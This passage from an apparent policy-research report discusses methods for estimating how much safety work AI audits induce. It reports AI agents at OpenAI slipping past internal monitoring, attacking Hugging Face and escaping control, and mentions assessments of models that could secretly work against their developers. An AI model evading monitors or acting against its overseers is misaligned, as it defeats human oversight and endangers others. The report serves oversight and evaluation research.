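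The search period adds to the problem because it began at the start of 2023, before any company had signed. The first seven companies signed in July of that year, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. A company that began outside red-teaming in February 2023 would earn the point for it, even though it started months before making the promise. For Apple, about 18 of the 24 months searched came before it signed.

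Comparing early and late signatories doesn't help show whether the commitments work. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues think this is more likely because the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The first group's extra time is a weak explanation, since the two groups signed only two months apart and both had more than 15 months before the scoring.

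One recommendation is that future commitments require companies to account for what they did, for example in a public report six months later. One purpose would be to clarify whether the commitment changed what companies did. Such a report would be more useful if each company also published a list of its existing practices on the day it signed. Otherwise readers would have to take the company's word for its starting point.

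Developers' reports can also lead to the same work being counted more than once. Anthropic's public list of its commitments, which Wang and colleagues praise, matches each commitment to the company's actions, and some actions serve several commitments. A single programme of risk assessment can count towards the White House commitments, the G7 code of conduct and the promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. If each body claimed credit for the whole programme, the total would include the same work three times.

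### Gaps in survey answers

Outsiders can use a survey to request facts that companies don't volunteer. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute sent 35 questions to nine developers, and it printed the replies in Appendix B of its summer index. In one question, it asked for each technical safety team's name, mission and approximate number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once. It also asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. If companies had answered fully every year, outsiders would have had a rough version of the staffing data needed to estimate how much additional safety work audits cause.

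Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a staff number. It reported "10+" people in a team that works on product safety, such as preventing users from getting round a model's restrictions. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named teams.

The questions on outside testing covered who had tested the developer's latest model, what ties they had to the company, how much access they received and who could publish the results. None covered what the developer had changed because of the tests. Some of the wording also favoured developers. For example, one question asked for the longest continuous access that any evaluator received, so a developer that gave one team three weeks and five others four days each would give the same answer as one that gave all six teams three weeks.

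In their replies about publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said that they have the final say over what appears in the documents they release with their models, including the passages on outside testing. Researchers who count auditors' findings in those documents therefore count only findings that the developer agreed to publish.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. The appendix also seems to contain a copying error, because a reply about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro appears under both Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A researcher who used the table without reading the replies would record that OpenAI altered its model after the final safety tests, even though the reply is about Google's model.

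Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned the index's survey, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The five that replied have the five highest overall grades. Companies with more safety work to describe may be more willing to describe it. But replying also helps a company's grade directly, because taking part is one of the index's 37 indicators and the replies give the graders evidence they would otherwise lack. The difference in grades between the two groups therefore reflects some mixture of how much safety work companies do and how willing they are to report it.

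Missing replies also leave simple totals uncertain. Four of the five companies that replied (80%) said they had commissioned independent testing before releasing their latest model. The share among all nine companies would be 44% if none of the four that didn't reply had done so, and 89% if all of them had. Public documents can narrow that range, but there is much less public information about staff numbers.

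Non-response can distort a comparison over time even if every reply is true. xAI had answered earlier editions but stopped in 2026, the year its overall grade fell from D to F. If the weakest unaudited developers stop replying, the average for the remaining unaudited developers rises even though none of them has done more. The gap between audited and unaudited developers then shrinks, and a real effect of audits looks smaller than it is. Researchers can reduce this distortion by comparing only developers that replied in every round, but that leaves even fewer companies to study.

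### Omissions from developers' accounts of their own changes

Outsiders can rarely compare a developer's description of its safety work with the work itself. They can do so for changes to safety frameworks, the documents in which developers state which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. When developers revise a framework, they often publish a description of the changes, which a researcher can check against the old and new versions.

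In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions of seven developers' safety commitments. He traced 710 commitments from one version to the next, looked for new ones, and classed a change as material if it altered something such as a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it binds the company. He then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction.

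xAI published no account for its four pairs. The remaining eight pairs contain 392 material changes, and the developers' accounts failed to identify 64% of them under this strict standard. Under a lenient standard, which accepts an account that names the commitment or its general type without the direction or substance of the change, the figure was 30%. Google DeepMind provides an example of a vague account. An earlier version of its framework set one threshold at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI research relative to the rates of 2020–2024. The new version dropped the number and referred to "historical rates", while the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels.

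The rates depend partly on what Zhu counted. A developer that describes its changes section by section will miss more items if a researcher splits each section into many commitments. When Zhu counted sections instead, the rates fell to 49% and 20%.

Developers were more likely to leave out changes that weakened a commitment than changes that strengthened one. Under the strict standard, their accounts missed 70% of weakenings, which include removals and moves to other documents, and 52% of strengthenings. The share missed was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight pairs. Zhu suggests that the people who write these accounts may be enthusiastic about the new measures, and doesn't claim that developers hid anything on purpose.

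Whatever the reason, the developers' accounts give readers too favourable an impression. Zhu's counts imply that 205 of the 392 changes added or strengthened a commitment and 187 weakened one. The developers' accounts identified 83 of the favourable changes and 57 of the unfavourable ones. Favourable changes therefore made up 52% of all changes but 59% of those the developers identified. A weaker written commitment doesn't prove that a developer does less safety work, but a researcher who relies on a developer's announcements to track its safety policy will tend to see more improvement than there was. Accounts of internal work are unlikely to be more complete, since outsiders have no text to compare them with.

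Language models did much of the coding behind these figures, and no second human coded independently of Zhu. A Claude model made the first pass following his written rules, and he then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually. Claude models also did the three reliability checks. When two of these models recoded a sample, they agreed closely with his final codes on whether a change was material and in which direction it went. They agreed less well on whether the developer had announced the change, partly announced it or left it out. The score there was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. A human check is also desirable because Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote the frameworks in two of the eight pairs.

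The lenient rate is less robust than the strict rate. After comparing repeated runs of the model, Zhu moved 84 changes from "silent" to "partially announced". Those 84 changes account for about 21 percentage points of the lenient rate but don't affect the strict rate, which counts both categories as failures.

### "Would you have done this anyway?"

Even an honest developer has to estimate what it would have done without the audit. Evaluators of energy-saving programmes have long put a similar question to firms that receive subsidies for efficient equipment. They call a firm a free rider if it would have bought the equipment anyway. Froio, Kumar and Felder (2020) reviewed 120 studies of such programmes from 2006 to 2018 and found that most estimates of free riding came from surveys.

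Experiments can test this kind of answer because they estimate a programme's effect separately. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, used an experiment on a large US job-training programme to compare participants' opinions of the programme with its measured impact. They found no relationship between the two, but the opinions were related to how intensive the service was, how well participants were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had changed since before the programme.

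If a developer's staff judge audits in the same way, their answers will repeat the errors of a simple before-and-after comparison. A company that doubled its safety team while auditors happened to be there would credit the auditors with growth it had already budgeted for. A long and demanding audit would get more credit than a short one even if it changed less. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox describe their later book, *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, as the first attempt to assess such survey measures, although managers already used them widely. The book covers three programmes with experimental evaluations.

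Other experiments are more encouraging. McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, surveyed entrants to a business plan competition in which winners received US$50,000 on average. He asked them to imagine that their result had been reversed, and to estimate the percentage chance that they would be running a firm, how many employees they would have, and their monthly sales. Entrants in the control group, who had not won, estimated the large effect of winning reasonably accurately. In a study of cash grants and training for young people in Africa, Jakiela and her co-authors found that participants held "remarkably accurate beliefs" about how the support affected their choice of occupation.

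Both of these studies asked about concrete outcomes, such as whether a person runs a business. An audit's effect on a developer's safety effort may be smaller and harder to notice. McKenzie's accurate answers also came from people who had not received the grant, whereas an evaluator of audits will mostly question companies that were audited. Still, the results suggest asking about specific events and probabilities. "What was the chance that this fix would have reached users before the March release without the audit?" is a better question than "How useful was the audit?", because staff may answer the second by thinking about everything that has improved since the auditors came.

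Repeated audits can make a developer's answers misleading even when the questions are well worded. In its third annual audit, a developer may truthfully answer that it would have run a set of tests anyway, because the first audit convinced its managers that the tests were worthwhile. The tests would then count as planned work for the third audit, even though the series of audits induced them. An evaluator who asks only about the latest audit each year could conclude that the programme no longer had any effect.

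Evaluators also need a common unit before they combine answers. Froio and colleagues found that simply adding percentages for free riding and spillover gives inaccurate results. Similarly, a developer might say that an audit prompted half of its ten small fixes and a tenth of one large project. Averaging the two percentages gives 30%, but if the fixes took 2 staff-months in total and the project took 50, the audit prompted 6 of the 52 staff-months, or about 12%.

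### Correcting for misreporting

An evaluator who knows how often a developer misreports can correct for it. Let q be the share of safety work that the developer reports as induced and p the share that really was induced, both measured in staff-months. Let o be the share of planned work that the developer reports as induced, and u the share of induced work that it reports as planned. The reported share then consists of induced work that the developer labels correctly and planned work that it labels wrongly:

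q = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)o

Collecting the terms in p gives q − o = p(1 − u − o), and therefore

p = (q − o) / (1 − u − o)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from a test with known error rates. The table shows the correction for a developer that reports 30% of its work as induced.

| Planned work reported as induced (o) | Induced work reported as planned (u) | True induced share (p) |
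|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If a developer reports that audits induced 30 of its 100 staff-months of safety work, the true number could be about 7 or 50. A developer that wants to show that voluntary audits work might report a quarter of its planned work as induced and correctly report almost all of the induced work. Only about 7 staff-months would then be induced, and most of the 30 it reported would be planned work. A developer that is protecting its reputation might never exaggerate the auditors' role but claim 40% of the induced work as its own idea. The true number would then be 50.

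Changes in the reported share can be equally misleading. If a developer reports honestly and 20% of its work is induced every year, q is 0.20. If legislators then start debating compulsory audits, the developer might report a quarter of its planned work as induced. That would raise q to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40, double the true share, which is still 0.20.

The correction works only if the developer's labels give some information about what the audit caused. In the earlier example, the developer attributed all 20 staff-months in the log to the audit, so o was 1 and u was 0. The formula then gives 0/0, because the developer would have made the same report whatever the audit had caused. Estimates are also unstable when o and u add up to nearly 1. A negative p means the assumed error rates don't fit the reported share. Even a correct p covers only the work in the log, so it doesn't account for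 displacement.

To estimate o (the share of planned tasks reported as induced) and u (the share of induced tasks reported as planned), an evaluator can use dated records to work out which tasks in a sample were planned, then compare the results with the developer's labels. Suppose the records show that 40 tasks of similar size had approved budgets before the audit, and the developer reports 10 of them as induced. The estimate of o is 0.25, but with only 40 tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.40. If the reported induced share, q, is 0.30 and u is 0.05, the true induced share could be anywhere from zero to about 20%. A developer's error rates may also change with its audience, so an evaluator shouldn't apply rates from a confidential interview to the same company's testimony before a legislature.

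### Records that are harder to bend

The best records for estimating what a developer would have done without an audit are those it made for its own use, before it had a reason to care how an auditor would read them. Dated plans list the projects that managers intended to do. Not every listed project is completed, but past plans can be used to estimate the share that are. If a developer completed 60% of the safety projects in its earlier quarterly plans, a listed project had roughly a 60% chance of being completed without the audit.

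Approved budgets are stronger evidence than plans because managers had to give up something else to fund the work. They are also harder to rewrite afterwards, since a company's finance staff keep their own copies and its accountants may check them. But budgets lack detail, so a line for "model security" may cover both the work an auditor prompted and the work already under way.

Ticket histories can help an evaluator check developers' claims about when they planned a fix. A ticket is an entry for one task in the software that engineers use to organise their work, and the software usually records who created it, who took it on and when anyone changed its priority. A developer may say that a fix was already planned because a ticket for it existed in January, but the history might show that nobody updated the ticket until two days after the auditors reported in March. Developers who know an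 audit is coming can also create tickets for every problem they can think of, so an evaluator should look at when staff were assigned to a task as well as when the ticket was created.

Evaluators should keep their own copies of all these records. Zhu found that developers had altered the text of nine framework files without changing the version label, and two of those alterations were material. Anthropic published a list of changes across four versions of its separate compliance framework but withdrew the three earlier texts, so outsiders can no longer check the list. Zhu stored each file he collected with a hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone edits them. An auditor can do the same with a developer's plans and tickets on the first day of an audit, and a study could have developers seal their plans even earlier.

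Original records are also better than summaries, even summaries written in good faith. For one revision of its framework, Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the text and two written summaries of the changes. Zhu found that the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the summaries missed two of them under the strict standard.

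## Can a fix be traced to a single audit finding?

Dated records are easiest to use when an evaluator follows one fault at a time, from the day auditors discover it to a test of the repair. With a complete record, the evaluator can often judge whether the developer would have repaired the fault anyway, and roughly when. The method covers only work that starts from a specific finding, so it misses work done in anticipation of an audit or in response to publicity. It also doesn't show which other projects lost staff to the repair.

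### From finding to retest

Auditors find a fault and tell the developer. Someone at the company decides to act, staff make the fix, and the developer deploys it. An outsider then repeats the original test. Each step leaves a record, and at each one an evaluator can look for signs that the work was already under way before the finding.

| Step | Record of the step | Sign that the work was already under way |
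|---|---|---|
| Finding | The auditors' dated description of the fault | An earlier internal entry for the same fault |
| Notice | The first message or conversation that told the developer | Staff discussed the fault before that date |
| Decision | Approval of staff time for a repair | Managers gave the approval before the notice |
| Work | Dated code changes and hours logged | The changes began before the notice |
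| Fix | Release of the corrected version | Managers had already set the release date and didn't move it |
| Retest | The auditors' repeat of their original test | The fault is absent from an upgrade that staff had built before the notice |

The first row depends on what counts as the same fault. A developer could claim that an old entry such as "improve monitoring" covers almost any weakness in a monitor. An entry is good evidence of earlier knowledge only if an engineer could have used it to find and fix the fault.

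The date of notice is also easy to get wrong. Auditors who work on site talk to staff every day, so the developer may learn of a fault weeks before it receives a written report. An evaluator who uses the report's date would mistake a fix made in those weeks for work the developer had already planned. Auditors can prevent this by logging when they first mention each fault to anyone at the company.

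A retest confirms that the fix works, and it can also help estimate what would have happened without the audit. Suppose that in March auditors report a fault in a component the developer plans to replace in June. If the replacement, as it stood in March, doesn't have the fault, the audit brought the repair forward by three months at most. If the replacement has the same fault, installing it wouldn't have solved the problem, and the audit is more likely to have caused the fix.

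### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to test how well the company monitors its own AI agents. OpenAI uses an AI model to review what its internal agents do and flag signs of misbehaviour for human staff (Constantin 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). The two researchers could read internal code and documentation. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman 2026), they also interviewed about a dozen OpenAI researchers and engineers, and the exercise produced a 61-page internal report for the company.

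The researchers found several faults that they described as novel. OpenAI later told METR that it had fixed all the faults that affected the safeguards it had in use. METR and Redwood said they had not verified this. The public record therefore includes the finding, the notice and OpenAI's claim of a fix, but not OpenAI's decisions, the staff time it spent or a retest.

The improvement to the monitoring system had at least three parts, and the review deserves different amounts of credit for each. OpenAI staff had spotted one gap in coverage before the researchers arrived, and they fixed it during the review. The evaluators estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that this gap had left about 10% of eligible traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents unmonitored between May and July. A count of every fix made during the three-week review would include this one, even though the review didn't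 cause the discovery. The review may have sped up the repair, which an evaluator could check by looking at when managers assigned staff to it.

OpenAI was also expanding the whole system at the time. In a July 2026 post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a new model after incidents of its own and rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face then became public on the first day of the review. The review should not be credited with the expansion unless OpenAI's records show that its staff changed the design because of what the researchers told them.

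The novel faults are the best evidence of induced work, because a developer can't plan a specific repair for a fault it doesn't know about. Two outsiders found them in three weeks in a system that OpenAI's own staff had been running for months. The review probably caused these repairs or brought them forward. Still, OpenAI's expansion of the system might have removed some of the faults without anyone noticing them, and the evaluators didn't assess the changes in progress. OpenAI told the press that the findings "helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system", according to CNA. That would be true whether the findings reshaped the expansion or added a few patches to it.

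The review probably led to some repairs, but nobody outside can say how many or how much work they took. METR had agreed in advance to publish only a brief account, and OpenAI could redact whatever it judged confidential or sensitive. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had no right to describe what OpenAI removed, and that even the leaders of METR and Redwood received a redacted version of 38 pages. OpenAI could fill much of this gap without giving attackers useful information by numbering the faults and publishing, for each one, the dates of the first internal entry, the notice, the assignment of staff and the fix.

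A retest would be useful even if OpenAI described its fixes in good faith. Bot Mutiny points out that in March OpenAI said less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, whereas the evaluators later estimated that a single gap left about 10% uncovered. The figures are for different periods and may define coverage differently, but they differ enough that outsiders should check the company's account of its own monitor.

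METR had run a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year, in which one staff member spent three weeks testing part of the company's monitoring and security systems. METR reported in March that it had found several novel faults, "some of which have since been patched", which means that others were still open when METR wrote. The exercise also produced test material that METR expected Anthropic to use to improve its monitoring. If Anthropic did so, the audit caused work that an evaluator who tracked only the faults would miss.

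### Fixes after testing by government institutes

The two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 are useful evidence of an audit's effect because they had survived OpenAI's normal checks before release. OpenAI says that CAISI's team had early access to the product, which helped them understand its design, and later tested the released version. OpenAI had also done its own security testing. Unless OpenAI's staff knew about the flaws and released the product anyway, the company's checks had missed them. OpenAI might still have found them in later testing, in which case CAISI only made the fix happen sooner.

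How severe a fault seems also affects whether the developer would have fixed it without the audit. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, and changed its mind after further analysis. An internal team that found the same flaws and stopped at the first conclusion might have given them low priority. In that case, the developer's planned work would have found the flaws without leading to a repair.

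OpenAI also worked with the UK AI Security Institute on its safeguards against biological misuse. A third-party summary of the company's announcement, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), describes repeated cycles in which the teams probed the safeguards, strengthened them and tested them again. This suggests that retesting took place, but the description is based on the developer's own account and covers the programme as a whole, so it can't show that a particular fix worked.

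Assessors can retest only if the developer gives them the later version. In its reply to a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received both early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. An assessor with both can run the same test on each and see whether a problem disappeared before release. But developers keep training a model between versions, so the problem may have disappeared for reasons unrelated to the assessor's report.

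Some records also show how the developer responded to advice. In October 2025 METR published a summary of its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, together with OpenAI's follow-up. METR has also reviewed the section on automated research in two successive Anthropic risk reports, from February and August 2026. A repeat review lets the reviewer check what the company did about earlier criticism, although the company could have planned a change before the first review.

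### The overlap method

Auditors can estimate what a developer would have found without them by comparing their findings with those of an internal team that hasn't seen them. Suppose auditors find 20 faults and withhold the list until the internal team finishes its normal testing cycle. The team finds 12 of the 20. If the developer repairs the other 8 after seeing the list, those repairs can be attributed to the audit, although the team might have found the faults in a later cycle. For the 12 that the team found, the audit can at most have sped up repairs, provided that the developer would have acted on its own team's findings.

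Some of the 8 missed faults may not count as induced work in the long run, because the internal team will test again and could find them later. If it finds 60% of the remaining faults in each cycle, 8 of the 20 will remain unfound after one cycle, about 3 after two and about 1 after three. The number probably falls more slowly than this, because faults missed in one cycle tend to be harder to find. An evaluator should therefore report the number of induced cases with the period it covers. The sample of 20 faults is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share that the internal team would find in one cycle runs from about 39% to 78%.

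The ethical objection is that while auditors withhold a serious fault, attackers may find it, or a misbehaving AI agent may get past a monitor that staff could have repaired. People would be put at risk for a better estimate without having agreed to it. Auditors with a duty to report dangers promptly couldn't take part.

Supporters of the method can reply that nobody needs to delay a repair if both teams test at the same time. Each team dates its findings, an independent person compares the lists when testing ends, and the developer then gets both. This answers most of the objection, but a dangerous fault could still go unrepaired during a long test period. To avoid this, the auditors can report serious faults immediately and accept a less exact result. Suppose they report 3 of their 20 faults early, and the internal team independently finds 10 of the other 17. Nobody will know how many of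 the 3 reported early the team would have found, so the total it would have missed is between 7 and 10 of the 20.

Internal and outside teams already commonly test at the same time. OpenAI says that outside evaluations of its early models supplement its own. Keeping the two teams apart is harder. The METR and Redwood researchers interviewed staff on the monitoring, safety and security teams, and an engineer can learn a lot from auditors' questions about where they are looking. If that helps the internal team find the same faults, the overlap will be too large and the audit's effect will look too small. An internal team may also work harder than usual because it knows that outsiders are testing the same system. The auditors could limit both problems by testing first and interviewing staff after the internal team has handed in its list.

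The method counts faults, so an evaluator still has to convert the result into staff-months.

### Measuring time to fix

If a developer already knows about a fault, the main thing an audit can change is how soon the developer repairs it. Statisticians study such delays with hazard models. The hazard is the chance that someone fixes a fault in the next short interval, given that it is still open. If the hazard is a constant h per day, the share of faults fixed by day t is

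F(t) = 1 − e^(−ht)

A common version of the model lets an event multiply the hazard:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βD(t))

Here h₀(t) is the hazard without the event, and D(t) changes from 0 to 1 when the event happens. The multiplier e^β is called the hazard ratio. The model can also use faults still open when the study ends, because we know their repairs take at least that long. Leaving them out would make the developer look faster than it is.

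Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang applied this approach to software companies in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They used data on security flaws from CERT, a centre that passes reports of flaws to the companies responsible, and from SecurityFocus, a public database. They estimated that publishing a flaw made the company roughly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Companies also patched severe flaws faster, and patched flaws more slowly when someone other than CERT had disclosed them.

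The table applies that ratio to 100 invented faults, assuming that a developer under no outside pressure fixes 1% of its open faults each day.

| Days since notice | Fixed at 1% a day | Fixed at 2.5% a day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26 | 53 | 27 |
| 90 | 59 | 89 | 30 |
| 365 | 97 | 100 | 3 |

The median time to fix falls from 69 days to 28, which matters to anyone a fault could harm in the meantime. After a year, however, the developer has fixed almost all the faults in either case. A high hazard ratio can therefore come almost entirely from acceleration, so an evaluator looking for induced work has to look at the faults that would still be open after a long time.

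Arora and colleagues measured the effect of publicity, so their ratio doesn't carry over to an audit whose findings stay confidential. An evaluator could estimate a separate ratio for audits by comparing how long a developer takes to repair faults reported by auditors and faults of similar severity found by its own staff, measured from when it learned of each fault. If both kinds of fault need the same engineers, repairs to the audit-reported faults may speed up only because the other repairs slow down, and the ratio would make this displacement look like a gain. Comparing repair times for the internally found faults with those from earlier quarters would help reveal this.

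Publication dates can also mislead researchers who study AI audits. In September 2026 OpenAI set out principles it wants outside assessors to follow, including allowing time to fix findings before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This protects users, but the publication date may then depend on when the fix is ready. A researcher who had only the public dates might see that each fix came at about the same time as the report and wrongly conclude that publicity leads to fixes very quickly. Knowing when the developer was privately notified would prevent this mistake, so assessors should publish that date even when they can't describe the fault.

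### OpenAI's November 2026 assessments

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements covering four separate subjects. thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Access and length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, records of interventions and monitoring systems |
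| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that existing tests may have missed | Sampled versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own platform |

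The assessors can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information. Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers.

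Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information from Apollo, citing technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The article also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. thezvi added that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work.

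OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors can ask to speak to staff OpenAI has not approved in advance and can request official statements about things they learn informally.

The planned reports could show that OpenAI missed some problems, but they are unlikely to show how much extra work followed. METR's assessment comes closest to the overlap method. If METR finds failures in the training run that OpenAI's tests and monitors had not flagged, the comparison will give a direct count of what the company missed in that run. To learn what work followed, METR would have to return after OpenAI had responded. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second, broader test of its monitoring system, but the two have not settled its scope. If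 it includes the faults from the summer, it could supply the retest that the pilot lacked.

Transluce may learn more about release decisions, because it and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect the release of models. Goodfire's findings may lead to the most work, because OpenAI's researchers intend to use them directly. Their effects would also be the hardest to trace, since a joint team may never record who first noticed a problem or when.

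Records of individual faults are especially valuable in this period because many other things could increase OpenAI's total safety effort. ITPro reports that California sued the company over its safety record in the same week as the announcement. The lawsuit could explain a larger safety budget, but it would be a poor explanation for a repair that began the day after an assessor described the fault.

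Apollo's terms restrict its use of conversations with employees, one of the most useful kinds of evidence. Apollo can publish information from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that managers had shelved a repair and revived it only because the assessors were coming. That would be strong evidence that the audit prompted the repair, but if no document supports it and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

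## What can a before-and-after comparison show?

Comparing a developer's total safety effort before and after an audit can capture work that tracing single faults misses, and it needs figures from only one company. But the comparison uses the developer's past to estimate what the developer would have done without the audit. That estimate can be wrong because AI developers change quickly for reasons unrelated to audits.

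### The simple difference and the trend

Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff on the day of an audit and 140 six months later. The increase of 40 equals the audit's effect only if the team would otherwise have stayed the same size. If the team had been growing by 5 people a month before the audit, it would have reached 130 on that trend, so the estimated effect of the audit is 10 additional staff.

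The trend is an assumption too. Suppose the team grew from 70 to 100 in the six months before the audit. Those figures fit growth of either 5 people a month or about 6% a month. If the team had kept growing by that percentage, it would have reached 143 without the audit, and the audit would appear to have reduced the team by 3. Halfway through the earlier six months, the two paths differ by only about one person, so past headcounts can't show which is right, but a hiring plan approved before the audit might.

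### The interrupted time series model

Researchers can estimate the earlier trend and the later change together with an interrupted time series model:

Y = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D + error

Here Y is the number of safety staff in month t, T is the month of the audit, and D is 0 before the audit and 1 from then on. The coefficient a is the number of staff at the start of the series, b is the monthly growth before the audit, c is any immediate jump in staff at the audit, and d is the change in monthly growth after it. The error term covers everything else that affects the headcount. The estimated effect k months after the audit is c + d·k.

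In the example, b is 5 and the effect after six months is 10. The effect could be an immediate jump of 10 people (c = 10, d = 0), which adds 60 staff-months over the period, or faster hiring (c = 0, d ≈ 1.7), which adds about 30. A researcher could distinguish the two from monthly figures, but not from a single headcount six months after the audit.

The model has four coefficients, so estimating them takes at least two observations before the audit and two after. With only four observations, the model fits any data perfectly, which leaves no way to estimate the uncertainty. The table shows how precision improves with more data from before the audit. It compares the headcount six months after the audit with the pre-audit trend extended to that month, assuming that monthly headcounts scatter independently around a straight line with a standard deviation of 3 people.

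| Monthly headcounts up to the audit | 95% margin of error | Range for an estimated effect of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±30 | −20 to 40 |
| 6 | ±14 | −4 to 24 |
| 12 | ±8 | 2 to 18 |
| 24 | ±7 | 3 to 17 |

Real data would be less precise, because headcounts in neighbouring months aren't independent. Someone hired unexpectedly in March is usually still there in April. Companies also tend to hire in yearly budget cycles, so the data should cover at least one full year before the audit, and preferably two, to separate seasonal changes from the trend. But the company may have worked differently that long ago. For example, two years before the outside reviews of 2026, OpenAI had recently disbanded its Superalignment team.

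### Anticipation

The model assumes that the audit changed nothing before month T. Suppose instead that the developer learns of the audit six months ahead and starts hiring faster. Its team grows from 70 to 100 by the day of the audit and, as before, to 140 six months later. Without the audit, it would have grown by only 3 people a month, to 88 on the day of the audit and 106 six months later. The audit therefore added 34 people to the final headcount, but the model still gives 10. It misses 12 because they were hired before the audit and are counted in the baseline, and another 12 because it projects the faster hiring forward as the normal trend.

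Anticipation can also make the estimate too high. If a developer postpones hiring until it knows what the auditors want, its team will be unusually small on the day of the audit, and the postponed hires will then look like the audit's effect.

Researchers can reduce both errors by setting T to the month when the developer first expected the audit, but that month may be hard to identify. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised employee-level access for outside evaluators, and OpenAI made agreements with four of them nine weeks later, on 16 November. Staff knew during those weeks that evaluators were coming, so a study that set T to November would set it too late. thezvi quotes Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, as saying that in his last week he watched auditors negotiate with the company over access and scope.

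### Audits that follow bad periods

If auditors are sent in because a developer's safety work has dropped, that work will probably increase afterwards even if the audit has no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose a developer's safety work averages 200 staff-months a quarter but varies as product launches pull people away, and a regulator sends auditors after a quarter with only 170. If each quarter's variation is independent of the last, the expected figure for the next quarter is 200 with or without an audit, so a before-and-after comparison will show a false gain of 30 on average. If half of any shortfall carries over into the next quarter, the expected figure is 185 and the false gain is 15.

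Extending the trend can make this error worse. If the figures for the three quarters before the audit were 200, 200 and 170, a straight line fitted to them predicts 160 for the next quarter. An ordinary quarter of 200 then looks like a gain of 40.

Some of the closest outside scrutiny of OpenAI followed a bad period. After the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. After an attack that severe, later incidents were likely to be less severe whatever the investigators did. But there is less reason to expect the number of incidents to fall without new safeguards if losses of control were routine. According to California's legal complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI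 as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Audits on a fixed schedule mostly avoid this problem, because their timing doesn't depend on how the developer has been doing. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should therefore be easier to study than investigations after an incident.

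### Changes in the measuring instrument

A before-and-after comparison also requires the same measure on both sides. Even a staff-month may not represent the same amount of work from one year to the next. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. If agents also take over safety tasks, a developer could do much more safety work with the same staff, and a count of staff-months would miss the increase. The measure would have to include the computing power the agents use.

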